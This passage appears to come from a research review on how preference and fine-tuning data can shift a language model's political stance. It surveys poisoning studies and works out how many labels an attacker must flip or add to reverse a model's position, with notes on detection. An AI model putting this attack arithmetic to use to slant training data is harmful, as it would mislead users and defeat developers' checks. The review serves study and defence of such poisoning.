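A model's position also depends on what else is in the prompt. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how far arguments in the prompt change that position. It used 107 disputed issues and about a thousand human-written arguments from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website. A language model turned each issue into six neutrally worded choices between two statements, three with the "pro" side first and three with the "con" side first. The researchers ran each version 15 times, without arguments and with various mixtures of them. They tested five models on all the issues and four more on ten issues where the first five disagreed strongly.

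Without arguments, Claude Opus 4 often refused to choose:

| Issue | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Gun control | 83.3% |
| American socialism | 76.7% |
| Reparations for slavery | 74.4% |
| Sanctuary cities | 68.9% |
| Legal abortion | 37.8% |

The other models refused 0.2 percent of the time on average. When the prompt contained arguments, even an equal number for each side, Claude's refusals almost disappeared. A refusal rate measured on questions without arguments may therefore not predict well how often the same model refuses in a chatbot that searches the web.

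Arguments also changed which side models took. Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2 percent of the time when given only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B always judged the Affordable Care Act negatively when given only criticism of it. Adding one favourable argument cut negative judgments to 6.7 percent. Arguments sometimes had the opposite effect, as when those against banning TikTok made the smallest Llama 12.2 points more likely to support a ban.

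MillStone also has weaknesses. All five models given the full test chose the "pro" side more often than the "con" side on most issues, so if the questions always put the attacker's goal on the "pro" side, researchers could mistake agreeableness for a political lean. On several issues, the "pro" share was exactly five in six or one in six (83.3 or 16.7 percent). This pattern would appear if one of the six wordings reversed nearly every answer, or if the researchers' software coded that wording backwards.

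Longer contexts affect a model's positions even when nobody is arguing with it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models 51 political questions before and after giving them up to 80,000 words by or about conservative and progressive figures. Grok 4's stated positions shifted by 27.2 percent and GPT-5's by 13.5 percent. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which their choice of action implied a political stance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's actions shifted by 25.6 percent, about twice the 13.0 percent shift in its stated positions.

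The user's politics also affect a model's answers. In the main part of the audit, Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems. A scripted user revealed a view on a topic over several messages, asked a question about it, then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position about 93 percent of the time, and its average ranged from 4.82 for strongly conservative users to 8.40 for strongly liberal ones. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its replies to strongly conservative users and 3 percent of its replies to everyone else. Google's Gemma 4 refused all 900 times. Pressing had the largest effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash when the topic was Catalan independence. It took a position in 19 percent of its first replies and 95 percent after the user pressed once.

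All six systems moved towards the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but four of them gave almost the same answer about climate change to sceptics and believers. Researchers who test for tampering by asking each question once, as an anonymous user, would miss an attack that changes only how a model answers one group.

### How reliable are judge models?

Timoneda used two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They agreed 93.9 percent of the time on whether an answer took a position. Their stance scores had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the correlation was only 0.40 on gun control.

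The judges disagreed about gun control mostly on one-word answers. The user had asked whether people should have free access to guns, then pressed for a straight answer, and some systems replied only "Yes" or "No". The judges had instructions to score only the position in the answer, without the conversation around it. On a scale from 0 (free access) to 10 (near-total restriction), GPT-5.5 scored every bare "Yes" as 0 and nearly every bare "No" as 6, while Claude scored both as 5.

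This affected one of the audit's findings, that Grok's answers on guns followed the views users had expressed on abortion. When the two judges' scores were averaged, Grok's answers moved 0.27 points towards gun control for each step from conservative to liberal on a five-step scale. The figure was 0.43 with GPT-5.5 as the only judge and 0.11 with Claude alone, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The raw answers support the larger figures. A bare "Yes" to free access to guns made up 35 percent of the positions Grok took with strongly conservative users, and liberal users never got one.

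Human checks can also show whether judges mistake a mild lean for a refusal. Before the main study, Timoneda hand-scored 700 answers about abortion from an earlier GPT model. The judges excluded 555 of them, nearly all as refusals, but Timoneda had given 208 of the excluded answers a 6 or a 7, a slight lean towards legal abortion. The judges' average was within one point of Timoneda's score on 78 percent of the 145 answers they did score. If tampering produced only a mild lean, judges like these could classify many of the answers as refusals. The check was limited to one coder and one model, which never argued for restricting abortion.

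### Measuring from a clean-trained model

A shift is better measured from the clean-trained model's average than from the midpoint of the scale. Suppose a clean-trained model averages 6.8 on the abortion scale and tampering lowers its average to 5, the midpoint. The model has moved 1.8 points towards restriction, but judged by its distance from the midpoint, it just looks better balanced. Tampering that moved a model from 4 to 6 would not change that distance at all, despite the 2-point shift.

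The model before preference training is a poor baseline for measuring an attack's effect, because training on untampered data can also shift its stance. This happened on climate change when Bhatia and colleagues trained with PPO on ordinary preference pairs. Researchers who only compared the model before and after training would wrongly attribute such a shift to the attacker.

Researchers disagree about whether a neutral point exists. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that neither political neutrality nor "bias", meaning departure from neutrality, has a clear definition. They prefer to describe the pattern of a model's positions. AI companies tend to define neutrality by how a model behaves. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to have an agenda, and Anthropic tests whether Claude handles paired requests from opposing sides even-handedly. Timoneda replies that neutrality is itself a position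 on how to handle political speech, but still set a neutral range of 4 to 6 for abortion and Catalan independence before collecting the data.

The Catalan scale shows how much judgement that involves. Under Timoneda's instructions, an answer that says only that the matter must be settled within the constitution scores a 3 or 4, leaning towards Spanish unity. Someone who regards the law as neutral would give it a 5. A fixed reference point is easier to defend on a factual question, such as whether humans are warming the climate.

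Researchers who study tampering can leave this dispute open, because the difference between two models' scores is the same wherever zero is placed. But both sides must agree on what each direction on the scale means.

### What a sound test needs

A sound test compares a model trained on tampered data with one trained on clean data. It covers several issues, including some where the attacker pushes left and some where they push right, and reports refusals separately from stance. Researchers should word the questions on each issue in many ways, putting each side first half the time and making "yes" favour each side equally often. Both models should get the same context, usually an empty one at first. Researchers can then add documents and users with stated views to see whether the shift persists in ordinary use.

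Researchers also need to train each version several times, because random choices such as the order of the data can make models differ even when trained on the same data. If three models trained on clean data score 5.6, 6.1 and 6.5 on abortion, a single tampered model at 6.7 is weak evidence that the tampering had an effect. Collecting more answers from that one model doesn't help. Wachter and colleagues had 105 answers per prompt from each model but only one left-leaning and one right-leaning version of each base model, so their design can't separate the effect of the slanted data from random variation between training runs.

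Issues that the tampered pairs don't touch serve as controls. If a model trained on immigration pairs slanted to the right also moves right on taxes, the attack has affected more than the issue it targeted. If the model moves towards "yes" on taxes, guns and a non-political topic such as pizza, it has probably just become more likely to agree in general. Finally, people from different political camps should score a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include one-word replies and supposed refusals, the two kinds of answer that Timoneda's judges most clearly misjudged.

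## How far does one-sided preference data move a model, and does the shift spread?

Preference pairs that all favour one political side can move a small language model towards that side at little cost. Most attackers would control only part of the data, so this extreme case gives a rough idea of the largest shift to expect. There is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning on one-sided answers about one issue can also shift a model's positions on others, but very little evidence of such spread from preference training.

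### When every pair favours one side

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) built a right-leaning and a left-leaning preference dataset from posts on Truth Social, which has a conservative audience, and on Democratic-leaning Reddit forums. Llama 3 70B filtered out posts that didn't express the intended politics and wrote an instruction that each remaining post could answer. It then wrote two new answers to each instruction, one from each political side. For example, one instruction is about the effects of President Biden's policies. In the right-leaning dataset, the preferred answer describes harm to millions of Americans and the rejected one describes improvements in their lives.

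The right-leaning dataset had 2,800 pairs and the left-leaning one had 2,300. Agiza and colleagues used them to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO (β = 0.1) and LoRA on a single NVIDIA A40 GPU. At their batch size of 64, one pass through the larger dataset takes about 44 training steps.

During training, Agiza and colleagues gave the models five prompts, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). Both models moved right when trained on the right-leaning pairs, and Llama moved left when trained on the left-leaning ones. Llama's positions on the Political Compass moved the same way. The researchers plot GPT-4's scores throughout training but don't report an average shift, so the direction of the shift is clearer than its size.

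The five prompts are also a weak test. Two are identical questions about the model's political ideology, and the other three are about its opinion of the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. None is about a policy, so a model could score near 20 just by praising Trump and criticising Sanders. The Political Compass covers policy, but Röttger and colleagues showed how much its results depend on wording. Agiza and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on politically balanced pairs.

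Bhatia and colleagues came closer to testing a complete flip. They took 9,453 prompts on 11 topics from two public preference datasets and had a large Qwen model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one condition they always labeled the supporting answer as preferred, and in the other they flipped every label.

When the labels favoured support for immigration, DPO made a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model much more supportive. The paper reports a figure of 0.53, which by its own definition is the rise in the average probability of a supportive answer, although the wording suggests it could be the level reached. When the labels favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way, and opposition did not become its main stance. The model had leaned towards support before preference training, so DPO seems to strengthen an existing lean more easily than it reverses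 one. PPO hardly moved the model: the probability of support changed by 0.00 when the labels favoured support and by −0.02 when they favoured opposition. Even someone who controls every label may therefore fail to reverse a model's position.

These pairs are one-sided on each topic but don't follow a single ideology. The supporting answers favour abortion and immigration, but also the death penalty. Some of the shift could come from the model learning to speak well of whatever the question is about.

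More recent work has used preference pairs to make models speak for particular parties. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, simulated coalition talks after the 2019 Flemish election. They had Gemma 3 27B turn each policy in a party's manifesto into a citizen's question, a preferred answer defending the policy, and a rejected answer that either argued from an opposing ideology or avoided taking a position. They trained a version of the same model for each party, first with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then with DPO on the pairs.

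Preference pairs that reject noncommittal answers train a model to stop being neutral as well as to take a side. Van Mulders and colleagues argue that this stage is needed after supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of partisan text without directly lowering that of neutral text. Their argument fits how the two losses work, but they didn't test it, and left comparisons with an untuned model, or one that had only supervised fine-tuning, to future work. Each model could also look up passages from its party's manifesto during the talks, which might have made it partisan without any training. They report, without figures, that in early trials an untuned model acting as the broker favoured moderate parties and a party-tuned one did not.

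### Spread under supervised fine-tuning

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, fine-tuned models on one topic and tested them on others. GPT-4 wrote roughly 1,000 questions on each of six topics, including immigration, race, and crime and guns, and gave each question a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. Before training on a topic, the researchers removed questions that touched on any of the other five. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on the answers from one side.

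Both models usually moved in the intended direction on the other topics too. GPT-3.5, for example, leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), some rightward shifts came close to 2, the largest shift possible. Leftward shifts were often smaller, but the models started on the left on most topics and had less room to move that way.

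Much less slanted data also shifted the model, though not on every topic. Training on 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality moved Llama 2 from roughly neutral on immigration to about −0.7. The same number of right-leaning answers hardly changed its position on immigration but moved it right on the economy and race. The researchers also mixed 1,000 slanted answers with the 52,000 examples in Alpaca. The slanted answers made up about 2 percent of the total, and the model still shifted substantially on topics other than gender.

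These scores probably overstate what an ordinary user would see. Chen and colleagues' template for eliciting answers asked for a response reflecting "a distinct political ideology" and a clear statement of position. A model that would normally present both sides has little chance to do so under those instructions.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, asked whether barely political material could have the same effect. They wrote 200 technical economics questions, such as what the best tax base is, and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective. The answers were dry and factually defensible, and the instructions banned any mention of parties, politicians or culture-war topics. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each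 dataset.

To measure the effect on a prompt p, they computed

Δ(p) = s(p, fine-tuned model) − s(p, original model)

where s is the average score of several answers to the prompt, from 0 (right) to 1 (left). A negative Δ is therefore a move to the right. They define *breadth* as the range of topics absent from training on which the average Δ differs reliably from zero. *Amplification* is how much further fine-tuning moves the model than simply showing the original model some of the training examples in its prompt.

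The shift was broad. This table gives the average Δ for a selection of topics:

| Topic | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Food and drink | −0.11 | +0.14 | −0.01 |
| Neutral questions (e.g. jigsaw puzzles) | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

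Answers to neutral questions shifted much less than answers to political ones, which is evidence against the shift being a general side effect of fine-tuning. Scores from three other judge models matched the direction of nearly every reliable shift, but not the size. Averaged over ten ideological topics, the rightward shift was 0.14 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.21 with Claude Sonnet 5.

Graham and colleagues also had the models choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, which removes the need for a judge. The original GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning answer 70 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent after right-leaning training and 86 percent after left-leaning training. An earlier version of the test always listed the right-leaning answer first, which inflated the apparent rightward shift from 27 points to 38.

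### What the balanced control changes

The most important comparison is with the model trained on balanced answers, because that model moved too. The paper's headline figures compare each slanted model with the original GPT-4.1, so they include the effect of training on any economics answers, slanted or not. On criminal justice, for example, right-leaning answers moved the model 0.32 to the right and balanced answers moved it 0.11, so the slant accounts for about 0.21.

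On some tests, right-leaning training moved GPT-4.1 no further right than balanced training did. The original model scored −8.38 on the economic axis of the Political Compass, where negative numbers are left-wing. Right-leaning training brought it to −4.00, and balanced training brought it to −3.50. The researchers also gave the models 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, and a judge scored how extreme the answers were from 0 to 1. The original model averaged 0.09, while the models trained on right-leaning and balanced economics both averaged 0.28. The paper quotes some alarming answers from the right-leaning model, including claims about heritable differences between racial groups, but on average its slant made no difference to this score. Left-leaning training did have an effect beyond that of balanced training on the matching left-wing prompts, scoring 0.37 against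 0.22.

The same problem affects the replication on Gemma 3 12B, an open model that the researchers trained with LoRA. Left-leaning answers moved it 0.09 to the left. Right-leaning answers moved it 0.04 to the right, but balanced answers moved it further right, by 0.06. Gemma's forced-choice results did follow the expected order, though. It made left-leaning choices 21 percent of the time after right-leaning training, 32 percent after balanced training and 46 percent after left-leaning training. The claim that the shift spreads therefore looks well supported for GPT-4.1 and less certain for Gemma, at least towards the right. The researchers appear to have trained one model per dataset, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the smaller gaps.

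Data about musical taste produced a larger shift than data about economics. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 short questions about music and answered them with tastes they associated with American conservatives or progressives, such as preferring country music to hip-hop or the reverse. The conservative version moved GPT-4.1 from −8.38 to 3.38 on the Political Compass's economic axis and from −8.10 to 6.10 on its social axis, where positive numbers mean authoritarian. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a German government tool that matches voters to parties, the model's agreement with the far-right AfD rose from 24 to 89 percent. The progressive version used the same questions and the same short, opinionated style, but it moved the model further left, and the model then agreed most with Die Linke, a left-wing party. Because the shifts went in opposite directions, the style cannot by itself explain them.

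Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what sort of person would give the training answers and then answers other questions as that person would, though they do not settle on a cause. They also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that identified "general political neurons", parts of a network that connect its positions across topics.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

If the model already associates market economics with conservative views on crime, a few examples in the prompt might produce the same shift without any training. Graham and colleagues put five training examples in the original model's instructions and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. On economics questions held back from training, this produced most of the effect of fine-tuning. The rightward shift was 0.21, compared with 0.26 for fine-tuning, and the leftward shift was 0.17, compared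 with 0.24.

On other topics, the results differed between left-leaning and right-leaning data. Left-leaning examples in the prompt moved answers on criminal justice 0.18 to the left, almost as far as fine-tuning did. Right-leaning examples also moved them to the left, by 0.07, although fine-tuning on the same material moved them 0.32 to the right. Amplification on this topic was therefore much larger for the right-leaning data. A developer could use prompting to preview a dataset's effect, which takes less compute than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning may shift the model even when prompting doesn't.

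Mixing the 200 economics answers with 200 general ones reduced the spread unevenly. The left-leaning version kept about half its average shift and still moved on all ten ideological topics, while the right-leaning version kept a reliable shift on only two, the environment and science. GPT-4.1 already leans left, and the researchers suggest that a slant against a model's existing lean weakens more when diluted. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' result, though they used a different model and trained it with DPO.

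### Does preference training spread a shift too?

The results on spread from Chen and colleagues and from Graham and colleagues all come from supervised fine-tuning, so they may not hold for preference training. Agiza and colleagues trained on many kinds of political material, and Bhatia and colleagues tested the same topics they trained on, so neither experiment can separate spread from the direct effect of training.

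DPO might spread a shift more or less than supervised fine-tuning does. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model everything about an answer, including its tone and vocabulary. DPO mostly teaches the difference between two answers, so if both are equally dry and academic, the political contrast stands out more. But DPO's loss measures every change against the reference model, which may hold back shifts on topics the pairs don't cover. Graham and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, but the left-leaning and right-leaning answers to their 200 questions would make natural preference pairs for testing this.

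PPO can also limit the shift, because the language model learns only from scores on the prompts it answers during training. A slanted reward model may therefore have no effect on a topic that never comes up. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) found something similar with opinions about countries. The Starling 7B reward model's ratings of countries correlated with those of US citizens in Gallup polls, but language models of the same family varied only slightly in how they ranked countries. The paper concludes that a language model keeps its base model's preferences if questions about countries don't appear in preference training.

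One DPO experiment looked for transfer between topics using PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked to language models and rated the replies. Researchers at Stanford took about 600 preference pairs per country from raters in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, and included only conversations with no set political or moral theme. They trained a separate copy of a very small model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, on each country's pairs, then compared each copy's answers to international survey questions with those of people in the four countries.

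The models did not reliably take on the opinions of the raters' countries. The American and British versions matched their own country slightly better than the others, by about 0.02 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and the Chilean and Mexican versions matched theirs slightly worse. All four differences could be due to chance. The result is mildly reassuring about honest raters, whose nationality seems to have no noticeable effect on a model's politics through everyday conversations. It is weak evidence about tampering, because nobody had chosen the pairs to favour a side, and a model with half a billion parameters may be too small to show the effect.

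Preference data can carry some traits indirectly. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) tested whether it could pass on a liking for a particular animal, using DPO on up to 30,000 pairs. DPO passed on the preference most strongly for cats and lions. A second round of supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect for every animal tested, while a second round of DPO generally had a weaker effect. These results make it more plausible that a political shift could spread through preference training, but they don't demonstrate it, because a favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a view on immigration.

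### Why spread matters to attackers and defenders

Spread to other topics is mostly a nuisance for an attacker who wants to change a model's stance on one issue. Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to argue for admitting fewer refugees. If the tampered pairs also move it right on crime, the environment and health, many more users could notice, and so could a developer who runs a general political test. The same applies if an attacker who wants more refugees admitted also moves the model left on taxes. Spread would help an attacker who wants to shift the model's whole outlook, because pairs on one topic would affect many others.

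Developers may find a shift easier to detect if it spreads. On a test that averages eight issues, a two-point shift on immigration alone moves the average by only 0.25 points, which can be easy to miss. If the other seven issues each move half a point in the same direction, the average moves by 0.69 points.

When a shift spreads across topics, its cause is harder to find. A developer who sees a model move right on crime would naturally inspect the training data about crime, but in Graham and colleagues' experiment the data responsible was about economics or music. If preference training spreads shifts in the same way, a search limited to pairs about the affected topic could miss the tampering.

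Ordinary business data can produce a broad shift, so such a shift isn't proof of tampering either. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 50 answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human-resources consultant focused on diversity and inclusion. The model moved 0.15 to the left on average across unrelated topics, nearly as far as it had after fine-tuning on left-leaning economics. Market-oriented answers to 62 practical questions about business and finance moved it 0.14 to the right. A company could easily collect either dataset for an office assistant without intending to change the model's politics.

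## How many pairs would have to be flipped or added in theory?

An attacker who controls only part of a preference dataset has to outweigh the genuine labels on the same issue. For a model choosing between two fixed answers, a short calculation gives the exact number of pairs the attacker must flip or add. This case is far simpler than real training, but it shows how tampering with a very small share of the dataset could reverse a stance, and why that share means little unless we know how many pairs concern the issue.

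### Two answers to one prompt

Suppose a dataset repeats one prompt about refugees many times, always with the same two answers. Answer A argues for admitting more refugees, and answer B argues for admitting fewer. A is labeled as preferred in n_A of these pairs, and B in n_B. Swapping A and B throughout gives the same attack in the opposite political direction.

The DPO loss on these pairs then depends on a single quantity:

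h = β · ( log[π(B)/π(A)] − log[π₀(B)/π₀(A)] )

As before, π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model, so h measures how far training has shifted the odds towards B. Each pair preferring B adds −log σ(h) to the loss, and each pair preferring A adds −log σ(−h). The total is smallest where the two groups of labels push equally hard in opposite directions:

n_B · σ(−h) = n_A · σ(h)

Since σ(h)/σ(−h) = exp(h), this means h = log(n_B/n_A). Putting that back into the definition of h gives the odds in the trained model:

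π(B)/π(A) = [π₀(B)/π₀(A)] · (n_B/n_A)^(1/β)

The trained model's odds are the reference model's odds times r^(1/β), where r is the ratio of labels. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent formula for both DPO and training with a reward model, and uses it to explain why preference training makes a model's answers less varied. The paper reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the exponent between 10 and 100.

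B becomes the likelier answer once n_B/n_A exceeds [π₀(A)/π₀(B)]^β. Pairs on other subjects don't enter the formula at all.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 40,000 pairs, 400 of which are the refugee pair. Suppose also that β is 0.1 and that the reference model gives answer A 90 percent of the time, so its odds are 9 to 1 in favour of A. Since 9 to the power 0.1 is about 1.246, labels favouring B must outnumber labels favouring A by at least 1.246 to 1, which means at least 222 of the 400.

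If honest labels split 60:40 for A, A starts with 240 labels and B with 160, and the attacker has to flip 62 labels from A to B. An attacker who adds new pairs instead has to raise B's total to 299, which takes 139 additions, because A keeps all 240 of its labels. A 90:10 split requires many more flips or additions.

| Honest labels, A:B | Tampering needed | Tampering rate | On-topic share |
|---|---|---|---|
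| 60:40 | 62 flips | 0.155% | 15.5% |
| 60:40 | 139 additions | 0.35% | 25.8% |
| 90:10 | 182 flips | 0.455% | 45.5% |
| 90:10 | 409 additions | 1.01% | 50.6% |

The last two columns describe the same attack, as 0.155 percent of all pairs and 15.5 percent of on-topic pairs, but only the on-topic share reflects how hard the attack is. If the developer added 360,000 pairs about cooking and programming, the attacker would still need 62 flips, and the overall tampering rate would fall to 0.0155 percent. If the dataset had only 40 refugee pairs with the same 60:40 split, 7 flips would be enough. This fits Hillel and colleagues' conclusion that the number of tampered examples matters more than their share, although honest labels on the same issue do make the attack harder.

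A flip has more effect than an addition because it takes a label from A and gives one to B. With a neutral reference model, one flip would have the same effect as two additions. Here it has the same effect as about 2.25 additions, because each label A loses also lowers the number B needs by 1.246. An attacker can flip only the relevant pairs that already exist, but can add any number of pairs.

### Why divided issues are the cheapest to move

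The closer the honest labels are to an even split, the fewer labels the attacker has to change. In the example, the attacker needs 22 flips for an even split, 62 for a 60:40 split and 182 for a 90:10 split. An attacker would therefore have to change fewer labels on a topic that divides annotators, such as abortion or immigration, than on a question where nearly all of them agree.

Raters normally disagree to some extent even on everyday preference data. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37 percent disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, though they note that much of it may be random noise. If every pair were equally contested, that rate would imply a split of roughly 75:25. Producing that split in the example would take 122 flips.

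The model's answers don't reveal how divided the labels were. With β at 0.1, a model trained on clean data gives answer A 99.8 percent of the time when the labels split 60:40, and practically always when they split 90:10. The two models would look equally firm to a tester, although reversing the first takes about a third as many flips as reversing the second.

The change is also abrupt. For the 60:40 case, the formula gives these results:

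| Flips | Labels preferring B | Trained model gives B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 of 400 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 180 | 1.5% |
| 40 | 200 | 10% |
| 50 | 210 | 23% |
| 62 | 222 | 50.3% |
| 80 | 240 | 86% |
| 100 | 260 | 98% |

An experiment that flipped 20 labels and found almost no effect would say little about the danger of flipping 80.

At 50 flips, most of the labels mark B as the better answer, but the model still gives A 77 percent of the time because the reference model's lean towards A outweighs the narrow majority for B. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the general condition for this in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They treat it as a defect, since the model ends up favouring the answer people rejected, and propose a training constraint to prevent it. When the majority comes from tampering, though, the same effect protects the model's earlier stance.

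The reference model's lean offers no protection against an attack in the same direction. Suppose honest labels had split 60:40 for B, which would make B the trained model's usual answer. An attacker could then restore A with 19 flips, whereas the opposite change takes 62. Bhatia and colleagues' DPO experiments showed a similar asymmetry.

The higher β is, the more flips it takes to overcome the reference model's lean. The 60:40 case takes 43 flips when β is 0.01, only two more than the 41 that give B a majority of the labels, and 201 flips when β is 1.

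### What the example leaves out

The example allows only two answers, but a real model can also argue both sides or decline to take a position. Labels comparing A with B determine only the odds between those two answers. B could become more likely than A while both became rare, and a test of the model's stance would then show mostly neutral answers.

Real datasets also contain many different prompts and seldom repeat a pair, so a large enough model could in principle fit every label separately, honest or tampered. Each pair would then have one label for its preferred answer and none against, and the formula would give infinite odds. Labels on different prompts can outweigh one another only to the extent that the model generalises between those prompts. Generalisation could help an attacker if flips on asylum pairs also change answers about refugees, or hinder one if honest labels on border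 policy counteract the flips.

Training usually stops before the model reaches the optimum, and the model approaches it slowly when the majority is narrow. With 222 labels for B and 178 against, the two sides nearly cancel, and the initial push towards B is only 11 percent as strong as it would be if all 400 labels agreed. If the training run is short, an attacker would therefore need a wider margin than 222 to 178.

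Yang, Zhang and colleagues add that DPO's training signal weakens as the model moves away from the reference model, so the model can get stuck before the preferred answer becomes more likely than the other. This effect is small in the refugee example, where the weight on each label preferring B falls from 0.50 to 0.445 by the time the two answers are equally likely. But answers of several paragraphs can differ in log-probability by far more than the 2.2 units assumed here. If the gap were 50 units, the weight would fall below 0.01 before the two answers became equally likely.

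The formula can also be badly wrong. If every label favors the anti-immigration response, it predicts a model that always opposes immigration, which is not what Bhatia and colleagues found. The example illustrates how the label split, β and the reference model interact, but it can't predict how many flips a real dataset would need.

### The fewest flips that produce a chosen reward model

When pairs differ, some flips have more effect than others, so counting labels is no longer enough. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest set of flips that would produce a reward model the attacker has chosen. They assume the attacker is an annotator who knows the whole dataset and can change any label, but can't edit prompts or answers.

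They assume that the reward model describes each answer with n numerical features, multiplies each feature by a trained weight and adds up the results. At first they keep the features fixed and train only the weights. They prove that the labels then affect the finished reward model only through n totals, one for each feature. If a dataset has far more pairs than features, many different sets of flips therefore lead to the same reward model.

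To find the cheapest set, they start from any attack that works. Let δ list the changes that attack makes to the labels, let Φ be the table of feature differences between the two answers in each pair, and let ζ be an alternative list of changes. The problem is then to

minimise the total size of ζ, subject to Φζ = Φδ

with each label's probability staying between 0 and 1. This is a convex problem, meaning that any solution which no small adjustment can improve is also the best one overall. It is convex only because they let the attacker change the probability of a label by any fraction, whereas a real label is either flipped or left alone.

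Their bounds use p = Φ†Φδ, where Φ† is the pseudo-inverse of Φ, a generalisation of the ordinary matrix inverse. The vector p is the part of the planned changes that the reward model can register. If cost means the number of flips, then

least cost ≥ (sum of the squared entries of p) / (largest entry of p, ignoring signs)

For the refugee example, every entry of p has the size 62/400, and the bound comes out at exactly 62.

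The upper bound is the smaller of two costs, that of the original attack δ and that of the mixture

(a·δ + b·p) / (a + b)

Here a is how far the probabilities would fall outside the range 0 to 1 if the attacker applied p directly, and b is the smallest distance from any of the original attack's probabilities to 0 or 1. If that attack uses ordinary labels, each with a probability of exactly 0 or 1, b is zero. The mixture is then the same as the original attack whenever a is positive, so the theorem guarantees no saving. Kusaka and colleagues still found savings in tests on synthetic data once the dataset had at least about five times as many pairs as features.

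Kusaka and colleagues also prove that adding features to a fixed set never reduces the number of pairs an attacker must flip or add, which suggests that richer reward models are harder to manipulate. The guarantee weakens when training also changes the features, as it does in practice. The same labels can then fit several reward models equally well, and the theoretical minimum can be much lower. The researchers think this lower minimum understates how many pairs an attacker would need, because real training is unlikely to find the particular features it requires.

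In their tests, which did not involve politics, they tried to make language models give longer answers. They began with an existing attack that flipped 5 percent of the labels, used their method to reduce the number of flips, and trained three models with DPO on each version of the data.

| Dataset and model | Flips saved | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|
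| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

As the theory predicts, the method reduced the size of the attack more on HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs) than on PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs). But the reduced attack on HH-RLHF was also weaker, and for Phi-3.5-mini it lost half its effect. On a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features, the method did not reduce the size of the attack at all.

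Even the smallest of these attacks flipped about 3.5 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, or some 5,600. That figure isn't comparable to the 0.155 percent in the refugee example. Almost any pair of answers differs in length, so almost every pair is relevant to this target, and the share of the whole dataset flipped is nearly the same as the share of relevant pairs flipped. The proofs also assume the attacker wants one particular reward model. Someone who only wants to reverse a stance on refugees would accept many different reward models, and might reach one of them with fewer flips.

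### The fixed effect of a flip under log-linear DPO

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study flipped preference pairs under DPO. They assume a log-linear model, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(w·ψ). The vector ψ contains fixed features of the prompt and answer and has a norm of at most 1. Training changes only the weights w.

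For one pair, let d be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and let m be the preferred answer's current lead in DPO's implicit reward. The pair's contribution to the gradient, which determines the next training step, is

before the flip: −β · σ(−m) · d

after the flip: +β · σ(m) · d

The difference is β · d, because σ(m) and σ(−m) always add up to 1. A flip therefore shifts the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training, whatever the current weights are. A label that contradicts the model still has a stronger effect on the gradient than one that confirms it. The two strengths are 0.88 and 0.12 if the preferred answer leads by two points, and 0.50 each if the lead is zero.

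The combined effect of several flips is then the sum of their separate shifts. To make training settle on a chosen set of weights, the attacker needs flips whose shifts cancel g, the gradient of the untampered loss at those weights. Deciding whether any such set exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. A simple lower bound still follows. Two feature lists of length at most 1 can differ by at most 2, so each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, and

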